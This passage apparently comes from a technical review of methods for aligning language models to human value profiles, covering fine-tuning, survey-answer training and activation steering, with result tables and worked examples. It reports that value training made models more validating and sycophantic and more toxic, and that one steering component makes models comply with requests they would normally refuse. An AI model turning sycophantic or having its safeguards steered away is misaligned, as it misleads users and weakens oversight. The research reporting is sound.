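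In the second task, the model read an argument and rated the argument's similarity to its own view on the six-point scale of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The target rating was the profile's score for the value in the argument, randomly rounded up or down, with the fractional part as the probability of rounding up. A score of 4.2 became 4 in about 80% of examples and 5 in the rest.

Kang and colleagues then gave the trained models the questionnaire itself. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average squared difference from the target profile. The error was 0.034, compared with 0.189 for the same model with the profile and value definitions in its prompt, and 0.146 for the May 2023 version of ChatGPT with a similar prompt. On the original scale, the trained models were off by roughly 0.9 points and ChatGPT by 1.9. Most of the improvement came from the rating task.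 Training on that task alone gave an error of 0.053. Training on arguments alone gave 0.182, probably in part because the cut-off at 3 treats scores of 3.1 and 6 the same.

Training's advantage over prompting nearly disappeared when the models answered questions about whether they would act like the people in everyday scenarios. The error was 0.071 after training and 0.073 with a prompt, and the improvement was statistically significant only for achievement and self-direction. The test also involved no real behaviour. It relied on the assumption that someone who scores 4 on a value, or 0.6 after rescaling, would side with that value in 60% of the scenarios.

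Training reduced the model's average error in predicting real survey answers about politics, well-being and other topics from 0.137 to 0.099, but raised the error on questions about democracy from 0.072 to 0.140. A model can therefore reproduce a group's value profile accurately and still predict some of the group's opinions less well than it did before training.

### Training towards a point in value space

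Value injection needs an example answer for every prompt. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes scoring whatever the model writes and rewarding the model when its response is close to a target profile. Each response is represented by ten numbers, one for each value. A number is +1 if the response supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. The response and the target profile are both points in the same ten-dimensional space.

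The first version of the dataset contains 5,000 responses to questions designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks how much hitmen cost. A response that warns about the law and offers help scores +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. A response that lists prices scores +1 on achievement, because it completes the task, and −1 on conformity and security.

To see how the objective works, take only security and achievement, and suppose the target is 0.8 for security and 0.4 for achievement. With ordinary straight-line distance, the calculation is:

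| Response | Security | Achievement | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the law | +1 | 0 | √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45 |
| Lists prices | −1 | +1 | √(1.8² + 0.6²) = 1.90 |
| Supports both values | +1 | +1 | √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63 |

Training that rewards a small distance would make the warning more likely and the price list less likely. It would also favour the warning over a response that supports both values, because that response expresses more achievement than the target specifies.

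Scoring one response at a time also causes a problem in this example. To average 0.4 for achievement, the model would have to support achievement in some responses and leave it out of others. But 0 is closer to 0.4 than 1 is, so each response scores better if it leaves achievement out, and the trained model might never express it. Measuring the distance between the target and the average of many responses would avoid this.

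Straight-line distance also ignores the circle. If the target calls for conformity, a response that expresses only tradition is exactly as far from the target as one that expresses only stimulation, although Schwartz's theory treats tradition as close to conformity and stimulation as in conflict with it.

Training of this kind also depends on the model that assigns the scores. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B as an evaluator, using GPT-4 labels that people corrected where GPT-4's answers disagreed. The evaluator was 83% accurate overall but only 63% accurate for benevolence. It reached 94% for stimulation, probably because stimulation seldom came up and 0 was usually the right answer. Training would reward any systematic mistakes the evaluator made. Han and colleagues' doubts about the FULCRA labels apply here too.

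In this first version, Yao and colleagues describe the training method but report no results from it. Ye and colleagues later trained a model towards a target set of values, with the inconclusive results described earlier.

### Training on survey answers alone

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, asked whether survey ratings are enough to change a model's behaviour. They wrote 594 short first-person statements expressing the ten values, such as one about setting high standards and working hard to meet them. They combined these with differently worded survey questions to produce about 16,000 examples.

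Each model first rated all the statements from 1 to 6. To lower security, for example, the researchers changed the rating of every security statement to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values to try to stop those values from moving, and fine-tuned the model on the results. They trained one rank-256 adapter per value for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B. They also trained a control version of each model in the same way, with none of the ratings changed.

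On statements left out of training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.3 points for Falcon, 2.4 for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen. Ratings of the other values changed by an average of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points. When hedonism was the target, its ratings fell by only 0.6 points or less in every model, and did not fall in Falcon. However, the number of ratings for each value suggests that the test included only one hedonism statement, so this may be weak evidence about hedonism in general.

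General ability declined slightly. Average scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points compared with the original models, and scores on school mathematics problems fell by up to 2.0 points.

### From ratings to moral judgements

The main test used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o picked the central value in each post and predicted the verdicts of people who care a lot or a little about it. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. People who value security highly should side with the writer, and those who don't should side with the friend. Two people checked 290 of these labels and rated them out of 5, with averages of 4.1 for the choice of value and 4.4 for the predicted verdicts.

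Nie and colleagues calculated the probability that each model gave to three verdicts: the writer was wrong, the writer was not wrong, or neutral. They then compared the trained model with its control:

gain = change in low-value verdict − change in high-value verdict + 0.5 × change in the third verdict

If lowering security moves 10 percentage points of probability from siding with the writer to siding with the friend, the gain is 20, because it adds the 10-point drop to the 10-point rise. The figures below are therefore about twice the shift in probability.

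| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Stimulation | 13 | 8.9 | 24.8 | 29.5 |
| Hedonism | 20 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 17.3 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | 243 | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 500 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Tradition | 31 | −4.6 | −3.6 | −1.4 |
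| Benevolence | 500 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Average, weighted by posts | 2,902 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 18.3 |

Self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism had significant gains in all three models, while power had a significant gain only in Llama. Qwen has the highest average, but its lead over Llama comes entirely from security. Without the security posts, the averages would be about 9.5 for Qwen and 10.2 for Llama.

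The published results for each model cover only posts about its target value, so they don't rule out the simpler explanation that training on many low ratings made a model harsher or more lenient towards everyone. Testing the security model on posts about the other nine values would help to show whether the effect is specific to security.

DPO did much worse on the same posts, with average gains of 1.1 for Falcon and 0.3 for Qwen and an average drop of 3.6 for Llama. Steering vectors also produced gains close to zero. Each DPO pair contrasted a statement with an opposing one written by a language model, so poor opposing statements may have contributed to DPO's weak result.

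Nie and colleagues also tried raising values by changing the target ratings to 6. Verdicts moved in the intended direction on average, but by only 0.6 for Falcon, 3.6 for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen. The models already rated most values highly, so training had little room to raise them. Users may be more likely to ask to raise a value than to lower it, but most of the evidence for survey training comes from lowering values.

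### Why conformity failed

Training lowered the models' ratings of conformity by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but their verdicts did not change accordingly. Prompts also had little effect on conformity in tests by Kim and colleagues and by Abbo and Belpaeme. Falcon's result depends partly on the scoring, because its gain becomes slightly positive (+1.7) if the third verdict counts for nothing.

Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of their conformity statements had caused the negative gains. About 75% of these statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", compared with fewer than 19% of the statements in each of the three higher-order groups other than conservation. They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements to describe things a person actively does, and retrained the models. The gains rose from −3.6 to 3.6 for Falcon, from −2.4 to 2.8 for Llama and from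 −3.0 to 2.0 for Qwen.

Rewriting active statements as passive ones reduced the gains. In Llama, for example, the gain for benevolence fell from 9.0 to 1.3. In Qwen, the gain for universalism fell from 14.6 to −11.8, so verdicts moved in the wrong direction.

These results support the explanation, although the rewriting may have changed the statements' meaning as well as how active they sounded. Wording also can't be the only factor, because lowering security changed verdicts in all three models even though nearly half of the security and tradition statements combined contained words of restraint.

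A further test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that record points and harmful acts. Training the models to value achievement less reduced both ethical violations and the game score, which fell by 3.1 to 9.6 across all three models. The game instructions, to complete achievements and maximise points, closely resemble the training statements. The models may have caused less harm simply because they played less effectively.

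Lowering power had no consistent effect on power-seeking. Llama's score rose by 5.5, Falcon's fell by 1.7 and Qwen's did not change. Nie and colleagues point out that their power statements were mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games record power-seeking in a character's actions. The results have no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

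### Harmful output from value-trained models

Training a model to match a person's values could also make it reproduce that person's harmful tendencies. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* by applying Kang and colleagues' method to Llama-2 7B with 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme profiles, with one value or one higher-order group set to 6 and everything else set to 1. The other 140 came from the European Social Survey respondents whose profiles were closest to these extremes. Each profile took about four GPU hours, for a total of more than 600.

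The researchers measured harm in two ways. First, they had the models complete sentence openings and used automatic classifiers to score the completions. One set of 3,000 openings tended to draw out toxic language, and another set of 17,700 mentioned people from groups that often face prejudice. For toxicity, each model wrote ten completions per opening, and the table shows how often at least one of the ten was toxic.

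| Version of Llama-2 7B | Toxic completion | Negative about the group |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained to correct grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained to summarise conversations | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Value training produced by far the most toxic text. The evidence on prejudice is weaker, since training on summaries led to more negative descriptions. The toxic language did not come directly from the value arguments, since only five of more than 8,000 samples scored above 50% for toxicity and none scored above 70%.

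The second measure used 1,030 harmful requests in 25 categories, with GPT-4o as the judge. Choi and colleagues used regression to find which values were associated with harmful answers across the 154 models, then looked for explanations in research on people.

| Value | More harm | Less harm | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | | Pleasure-seeking goes with risk-taking and rejecting legal norms |
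| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, violence, terrorism, privacy violations | Belittling others asserts dominance, but the training arguments often opposed violence |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | | Self-directed motives go with seeking sexual satisfaction |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity | Thrill-seeking can involve attacking others, but a debate in the training data was strict on offenders |
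| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | | It goes with political activism; the link to deception is unclear |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | | Loyalty to a group can lead to attacks on outsiders |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content | Social success depends on acceptable behaviour |
| Security | | Financial advice, including illegal schemes | Valuing security goes with less financial crime |

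The explanations are plausible but came after the results. Choi and colleagues credited human psychology for links that matched research on people, and the training arguments for two links that looked surprising. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 possible links, of which about 12 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A better test would be to predict the links in advance and then train on a different set of arguments.

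The scores for harmful requests also complicate the claim that value training makes models more dangerous. Choi and colleagues rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5 for the three strongest positive links between a value and a type of harm in one of the two sets of requests. On sexual content, the 11 models trained to prioritise self-direction averaged 4.10, while Llama-2 without value training scored 4.31. The models trained to prioritise universalism also scored below Llama-2, with 3.43 against 3.51 for deception and 3.50 against 3.94 for political campaigning. Llama-2 already complied with many harmful requests before value training, so the study doesn't show how value training would affect a model with strong safeguards.

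### Reducing the harm

Choi and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by telling each model to disregard the linked value in the current context. They compared this with a general instruction to be respectful and safe.

| Harm and linked value | No instruction | Safety instruction | Disregard the value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (self-direction) | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
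| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

Telling the value-trained models to disregard the value reduced all three harms more than the safety instruction did. The researchers take this as support for the links between values and harm. But being told to disregard anything may make a model more cautious. The researchers did not report a test of this with an unrelated value, such as telling the self-direction models to disregard tradition.

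The instruction had less effect on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, three newer models without value training. It lowered their scores by 0.07 to 0.52, and the plain safety instruction worked better in seven of the nine combinations of model and harm.

The increase in prejudice may also be smaller in larger models. Choi and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-3 on 56 of the profiles. In the 1-billion-parameter version, negative descriptions of groups rose from 6.8% to 19.6%. In the 27-billion version, they rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%, while putting the profile in the prompt raised them to 23.8%. The researchers did not repeat the toxicity test on these models, so it is unclear whether the effect on toxicity, the largest in the original study, also shrinks with model size.

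*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) reports a different pattern in models trained to express 15 values using parts of existing preference datasets. Positive values made the models safer, which suggests that value training need not increase harm. However, all 15 values made the models' language more human-like, and the models became more validating and sycophantic towards users. The study is not a direct replication of the work by Choi and colleagues, because it used a different set of values and a different kind of training data.

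## Steering by changing internal activations

A steering vector is applied while the model generates text, so a researcher can strengthen, weaken or remove it between answers without retraining the model. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, so researchers study it on open models. Nie and colleagues found that steering vectors hardly changed moral verdicts, but in other studies, vectors built differently have shifted questionnaire answers, written advice and choices between actions.

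### Building a vector

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for each of Schwartz's ten values. They had a model answer 26,334 opening questions from real users' chatbot conversations, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the target value. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets. For achievement, the set expressing the value included an answer in which the model advised a user who wanted a higher salary to learn new skills, negotiate and seek promotion, while the other set included one in which it advised a user to stop tying self-worth to productivity.

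Next, the researchers recorded the model's activations at each layer as it processed the answers. They averaged the activations over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, then over all the answers in each set, and subtracted:

v = average for answers that express the value − average for answers that do not

To steer the model, they added a multiple of v to the activation a at one layer, for every token:

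steered activation = a + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the steering. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B contains 3,584 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two answers that express security have activations of (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two that do not have (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), and their difference, (3, −1), is the security vector. If the model's current activation is (2, 2), steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 1), close to the answers that express security. With α = −1 it moves to (−1, 3), away from them. With α = 4 it moves to (14, −2), which is far from all four answers, and the later layers may turn it into nonsense.

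Averaging over the whole answer produced the most effective steering vector. With α set to 5, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by 2.43 points, while vectors built from only the first, middle or last five tokens raised them by 2.10, 0.13 and 0.96 points, respectively.

There are other ways to find a direction. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses principal component analysis to find the main direction in which paired texts differ. One can also train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of answers apart, then steer along the direction it uses. Han and colleagues found that such classifiers were very accurate, but steering with them raised Qwen's scores by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference between averages. The classifier's direction reflects whatever separates the sets most reliably, which can be a small difference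 with little influence on what the model writes.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Han and colleagues steered at different layers with strengths from 1 to 10 and chose the layer with the highest average score on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, nearly all the vectors worked best between layers 12 and 15. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the best layers were scattered from the first to the last, and steering was much less reliable.

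A quicker method is to pick the layers where the two sets of activations are furthest apart, as *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) does for Chinese social values. But the layer where a value is easiest to detect is not always the best one to steer. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) found that steering improved Phi-3.5-mini's answers at layer 16 but not at layer 27, where a classifier best predicted which values were relevant.

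Increasing the steering strength α raised questionnaire scores but lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test, so Han and colleagues used the highest strength that lowered MMLU scores by less than 5 points, which was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. Too much strength can also reverse the intended effect. On the Chinese version of the questionnaire, one set of vectors had an average effect on Llama 3.1 8B of +1.36 when α was 2 but −1.71 when α was 4.

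Steering too strongly also damages the writing, and the limit differs between models. Mittal and colleagues applied a push of the same size to three models and had a judge model rate the fluency of the output out of 100. Qwen's score stayed above 90, but Mistral's fell to 37.5 and Phi's to 9.4. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers models towards positive or negative feeling, sets the strength as a fraction of the typical size of each model's activations and caps it at a level where the text stays coherent.

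### Vectors from prompted and unprompted answers

Han and colleagues collected answers that express a value both from a model left to itself and from one told to prioritise that value, to find out whether the two depend on the same internal directions. They gave the model only the user's question for the unprompted vector, and added one of 500 instructions for the prompted vector, such as a profile stating that the model values stimulation and defining that value.

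The table shows how much each vector raised its target value in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values and five languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean). The researchers built every vector from English text. The last two rows show each vector's effect after the researchers removed its overlap with the other vector.

| Vector | Questionnaire (1 to 6) | Free-form answers (0 to 10) |
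|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both complete vectors worked, even in languages that weren't used to build them. The measured effect was larger on the questionnaire, where the gains covered 35% and 44% of the range, than in free-form answers scored by GPT-4o, where they covered only about 10%. The researchers had also used the questionnaire to choose the layer and strength, which somewhat favours the questionnaire results. This can't explain the whole gain, since the effect was larger in Spanish than in English.

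Most other models responded less. The average gains from the unprompted and prompted vectors were 0.90 and 1.81 points in Gemma 2 9B, 1.12 and 1.20 in Qwen3 14B, and 0.66 and 1.07 in Qwen2.5-32B. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores rose in English but fell by about 1.6 points in Korean, and the average change across the five languages was slightly negative.

Steering also added less to values that scored higher beforehand, with correlations of −.66 for unprompted vectors and −.74 for prompted ones. This is partly arithmetic, because the gain is the steered score minus the original one, so any random error that raises the original score lowers the gain. It is still plausible that some values had little room to rise, especially as Nie and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to raise values by training.

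The vectors also affected behaviour in the MACHIAVELLI text games. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power with the unprompted vector increased its power-seeking score by 6.6% and its ethical violations by 9.0%. The prompted vector increased them by 11.3% and 12.3%. Steering towards benevolence reduced power-seeking by about 3% and violations by 7.5% to 9.8%. Lowering power through survey training had no consistent effect in these games.

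### What the two vectors share

To remove the overlap, Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that points along the other. Suppose the unprompted security vector is (3, −1), as before, and the prompted one is (4, 2). The part of the prompted vector that points along the unprompted one is (3, −1), and subtracting it leaves (1, 3). This remainder is at right angles to the unprompted vector, so any effect it has must come from something the unprompted vector lacks.

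On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect after this subtraction, compared with 27% for the unprompted vector. Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors are stronger because prompting adds a component that unprompted vectors lack. The free-form answers support this conclusion less well, because each vector kept about half of its effect on them. The prompted remainder may do better on the questionnaire because it promotes a value's typical keywords, which the items often contain.

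The shared part seems to carry the meaning of the value. Han and colleagues looked for neurons (individual units inside a layer) whose output points in the direction shared by both vectors. Amplifying these neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points, compared with 0.86 for neurons specific to the prompted vector and 0.39 for those specific to the unprompted one. What the neurons respond to is less clear, since only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons had automatically generated descriptions that mentioned a recognisable value, and many of the others seemed to respond to common words such as "the" and "and". The shared directions for the ten values also form a rough circle, which *Steering Geometry* (2026) tests more directly.

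The part specific to the unprompted vector, its remainder, makes the wording more varied. When Han and colleagues steered with the remainders alone, distinct two-word sequences made up 40% of the total for the unprompted remainder and 20% for the prompted one. For achievement, the prompted remainder produced words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal", while the unprompted one produced "provide" and "consider". But with the complete vectors, the figures were 36% and 34%, and a length-corrected version of the measure showed no difference. Choosing the complete unprompted vector over the prompted one would therefore add little variety.

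The part specific to the prompted vector contains a general tendency to follow instructions. This part is similar for all ten values, and it also improved performance on a task unrelated to values, marking gender correctly in translations. The tendency may result from how the researchers sorted the answers. If a model is told to prioritise achievement and its answer does not express achievement, it has also failed to follow the instruction, so the subtraction captures both differences. The part specific to the prompted vector also makes models more likely to comply with instructions they would normally refuse because of their safety training.

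### Removing the context and limiting the strength

The two achievement answers quoted earlier differ in topic as well as in values, since one is about salaries and the other about self-worth. Averaging thousands of answers removes chance differences in topic, but not systematic ones. If questions about salaries usually lead to answers that express achievement, the achievement vector will partly represent the topic of salaries.

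Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, found this problem in texts that GPT-4o had written for and against security. Words such as "digital", "online" and "financial" were common only in the texts that supported security. The two sets shared just 3 of their 25 most frequent words.

Their method, ConVA, uses matched pairs of texts instead, and 100 pairs per value were enough. GPT-4o writes a text that expresses the value, then rewrites it to express the opposite while keeping the setting, pronouns and sentence structure as similar as possible. The two sets now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and those that differed were mostly about security itself, such as "safe" and "unpredictability".

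ConVA then trains a linear classifier on the activations from these pairs. For an activation e, the classifier estimates the probability that the text expresses the value:

P = σ(w·e + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, w·e multiplies each weight by the matching number in e and adds the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability. The steering vector is w, rescaled to a length of 1.

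The classifier also determines the strength. ConVA adds just enough of the vector to raise P to a chosen threshold P₀:

strength = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w·e + b)] / length of w

Suppose w is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, b is −2 and the activation e is (0.2, 0.1). The total w·e + b is −1, which gives a probability of .27. A threshold of .90 requires a total of 2.20, which is 3.20 higher, so the strength is 3.20 / 5 = 0.64. If the activation already had a probability of .95, ConVA would add nothing. ConVA repeats this calculation for each token at every layer where the classifier is accurate, except the last five layers. Jin and colleagues found that steering those layers made the text less fluent.

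Before steering, ConVA uses a gate, a separate model that detects values in text, to check whether the user's question is related enough to the target value. If it isn't, ConVA leaves the activations unchanged.

Three people rated answers that Llama-2-7B-chat, an older model, gave to 100 dilemmas. On average, they judged that 83% of the answers steered with ConVA prioritised the target value, compared with 49% for a fixed-strength vector built from averages and 38% for a prompt. They rated nearly all of ConVA's answers as fluent, but only about 86% of those steered with the fixed-strength vector. In one example, steering with that vector produced "holays" instead of "holidays". ConVA worked about as well when the model was prompted to act against the value. It was less successful with power than with other values.

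ConVA differs from the fixed-strength method in its training texts, its direction and how it sets the strength, so these results don't show that its classifier direction is better. They therefore don't necessarily contradict Han and colleagues, who found that classifier directions steer less well than differences between averages. The matched texts account for at least part of ConVA's gain, because it did worse without them.

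The gate limits how much steering harms accuracy, but perhaps only on questions unrelated to the value. On four MMLU subjects that Jin and colleagues considered unrelated to values, the original model answered 47.6% of questions correctly. ConVA scored 27.2% without the gate, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.5% with it. The gate protects accuracy by not steering the model on these questions. When a question involves the value, the gate opens, and the model may reason as badly as it did without one. Fluency ratings would not detect this. A better test would use questions that involve a value and also have a correct answer, such as a financial decision where one option is clearly safer.

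ConVA is also less automatic than the formula suggests, because the researchers set both thresholds separately for each value. The gate threshold ranged from .007 for hedonism to .6 for achievement.

### From abstract words to concrete decisions

A direction learned from texts about a value might represent only the vocabulary people use to discuss it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such directions also affect concrete decisions in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used ten values that differ from Schwartz's: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

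For each value, the researchers collected 800 short abstract passages, half of them about the value. GPT-4o rated each word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it related to the value, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict these ratings from the model's activations. The training data contained no stories or decisions.

In all six models, probes gave higher scores to stories and explanations of decisions that involved their own value than to those that involved the other nine. A probe for curiosity, for example, should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic, even if the story never uses the word "curiosity".

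Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along the probes' directions. This changed whether the models judged an event to be related to the value and which of two actions they chose, but not whether they judged an abstract passage to be related to the value. The researchers suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors that steering cannot easily move.

A simpler explanation is that the models were already certain about the abstract passages. The researchers removed events on which a model's judgement was too one-sided, but most of the abstract passages were either clearly related to the value or clearly unrelated. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of the answer "related" by 2.7. A probability of .50 then rises to .73, while .99 rises only to .996. The same steering would therefore appear to have a large effect on the events and almost none on the passages. Zhang and colleagues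 acknowledge that one-sided judgements are hard to steer, so a fair comparison would need abstract passages about which the model is unsure.

The main result doesn't depend on this comparison. Directions learned from abstract language influence choices in concrete situations, at least when the model picks between two written options.

### Separating values that occur together

A single answer often expresses several values, which makes it hard to build a separate vector for each. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steers with one value at a time, using ConVA's method, and generates a separate response for each, because combining several directions in one response made the output unstable.

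Mittal and colleagues examined the response pairs as a possible cause of the difficulty. They used 21 organisational values, such as innovation and confidentiality, and workplace scenarios that each involve several of them. They first compared responses that followed all of a scenario's values with responses that violated all of them. The resulting vectors were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity between .91 and .94 in the three models (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). Each vector mostly captured the difference between complying and not complying, whichever value it was meant to represent.

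The same thing could happen with Schwartz's values. Conformity and tradition often appear in the same answers, so their vectors could be similar because they came from overlapping sets of text, regardless of how the model represents the two values.

VIAS changes one value at a time. The model answers a scenario twice, once with a prompt that lists all the relevant values and once with a prompt that leaves one out. A judge model checks the answers, and VIAS keeps the pair only if the first answer follows the omitted value, the second does not, and both follow at least half of the other values. Out of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 remained for Qwen2.5-7B (an average of 18 per value), 753 for Phi-3.5-mini and 803 for Mistral-7B.

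The new vectors overlapped much less. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the average similarity fell to .09 in Qwen and .10 in Mistral, but only to .45 in Phi. Mittal and colleagues then combined the vectors into one and measured how often the models' answers followed every value relevant to the scenario:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
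| Prompt listing the values | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| VIAS vector | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Prompt and vector from all-or-nothing pairs | 67.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Prompt and VIAS vector | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

Combining the prompt with the VIAS vector worked best in all three models, but the improvement over the prompt alone was statistically significant only in Phi. In Qwen and Mistral, the vector alone did worse than the prompt alone, so it is at most a supplement to clear instructions. A second judge model, which was not used to select the pairs, gave lower scores overall but led to the same conclusions about significance.

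Less overlap between vectors did not let the researchers control each value separately. In a further test, the target value became less common in Qwen and Mistral. In Phi it became more common, but by less than half the average size of the changes in the other values.

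## Steering toward a person's whole value profile

The methods above mostly change one value at a time. A person's profile has ten or nineteen scores, sometimes with high scores on opposite sides of the circle, and one answer cannot serve every value equally. Kang and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each profile, which takes hours and fixes the profile in advance. Newer methods apply the profile to each answer as the model writes it, so researchers must decide how to combine values and which ones to leave out.

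### Several values in one instruction

Kim and colleagues also requested two or five values at once, using their graded instructions, which run from +2 (strongly values) to −2 (strongly rejects). They scored the changes as they did for single values.

Similar values, such as self-direction and stimulation, combined roughly as requested. A request for +2 on one and +1 on the other moved the answers further on the first, and swapping the numbers reversed the pattern. With opposed values, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. Even when the prompt told them to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, often one score dropped clearly while the other fell less or rose slightly. Someone who rejects social rules usually has more room for pleasure, so a person who rejects both may be hard to portray.

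When the prompt specified five values at strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the result depended mostly on which value received the +2. Negative requests usually weakened a value without reversing it. With universalism requested at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended up near neutral. Conformity could fall despite a positive request when universalism had the +2.

One of these prompts described a person who strongly values pleasure, strongly rejects excitement, weakly rejects independence, and weakly values success and power. It then posed the same choice between charity and a luxury as the single-value tests. Six open models all kept the luxury, mainly for the pleasure. Phi-4's answer also used the rejection of excitement, which had little to do with the question, on the grounds that donating would bring something new into the person's life.

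### Choosing values for each question

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh avoid irrelevant instructions by choosing two values for each question. A language model first rates how relevant each of the nineteen values is, with 0 for irrelevant, 0.5 for partly relevant and 1 for central. The rule multiplies this rating by the user's centered score for the value:

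selection score = centered score × relevance

The two values with the highest selection scores become the targets. If every relevance rating is 0, as with a purely factual question, the model answers without steering.

Suppose a user asks whether she should quit a secure job to start a business, which would leave her less time for her family. The table gives invented scores for four of her values.

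| Value | Centered score | Relevance | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction–action | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Benevolence–caring | +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Universalism–nature | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Security–personal | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The targets are self-direction–action and benevolence–caring. Caring matters more to her in general, but the question is mainly about independence. Nature is not a target because it is irrelevant to the decision.

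Personal security is relevant but matters less to her than her other values on average. The prompt therefore lists it as a lower priority and tells the model to put the two targets ahead of it. It can name up to two lower-priority values.

The formula can select an irrelevant value when few relevant ones matter to the user. If the business would not affect her family, caring would also score 0. Self-direction would still come first, but the second target would be an irrelevant value, because those score 0 and personal security scores −0.4. Requiring a positive selection score would prevent this.

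Poole and Jahanbakhsh used at most two target values because adding more than two steering vectors weakened each one's effect and made the text less coherent. They applied the same limit to prompts so that every method received the same number of values.

### Selection without a user profile

VISPA, the method by Zheng and colleagues that writes a separate steered response for each value, also selects values automatically, but based only on the question. It chooses from 31 values, made up of Schwartz's ten and others from research on culture, moral philosophy and AI safety. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another scores each value against the question, and VISPA uses the top six.

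For a scenario about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, VISPA selected benevolence (0.94), justice (0.91), virtue ethics (0.89), harmfulness (0.86), utilitarianism (0.85) and achievement (0.85). The reference answer listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA included achievement, which seems irrelevant, and left out universalism, the Schwartz value that covers protecting nature. The scores are also close together, which suggests that small errors could change which values it selects.

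Zheng and colleagues compared this selection with always using Schwartz's ten values, on a set of health-related scenarios and survey questions. They measured how many of the reference values an answer covered, how often the model reflected a requested value or other attribute, and how far its spread of answers was from people's. These are averages over six models:

| Measure | Ten fixed values | Six selected values |
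|---|---|---|
| Coverage of reference values (higher is better) | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy for a requested attribute (higher is better) | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Distance from people's answers (lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.222 |

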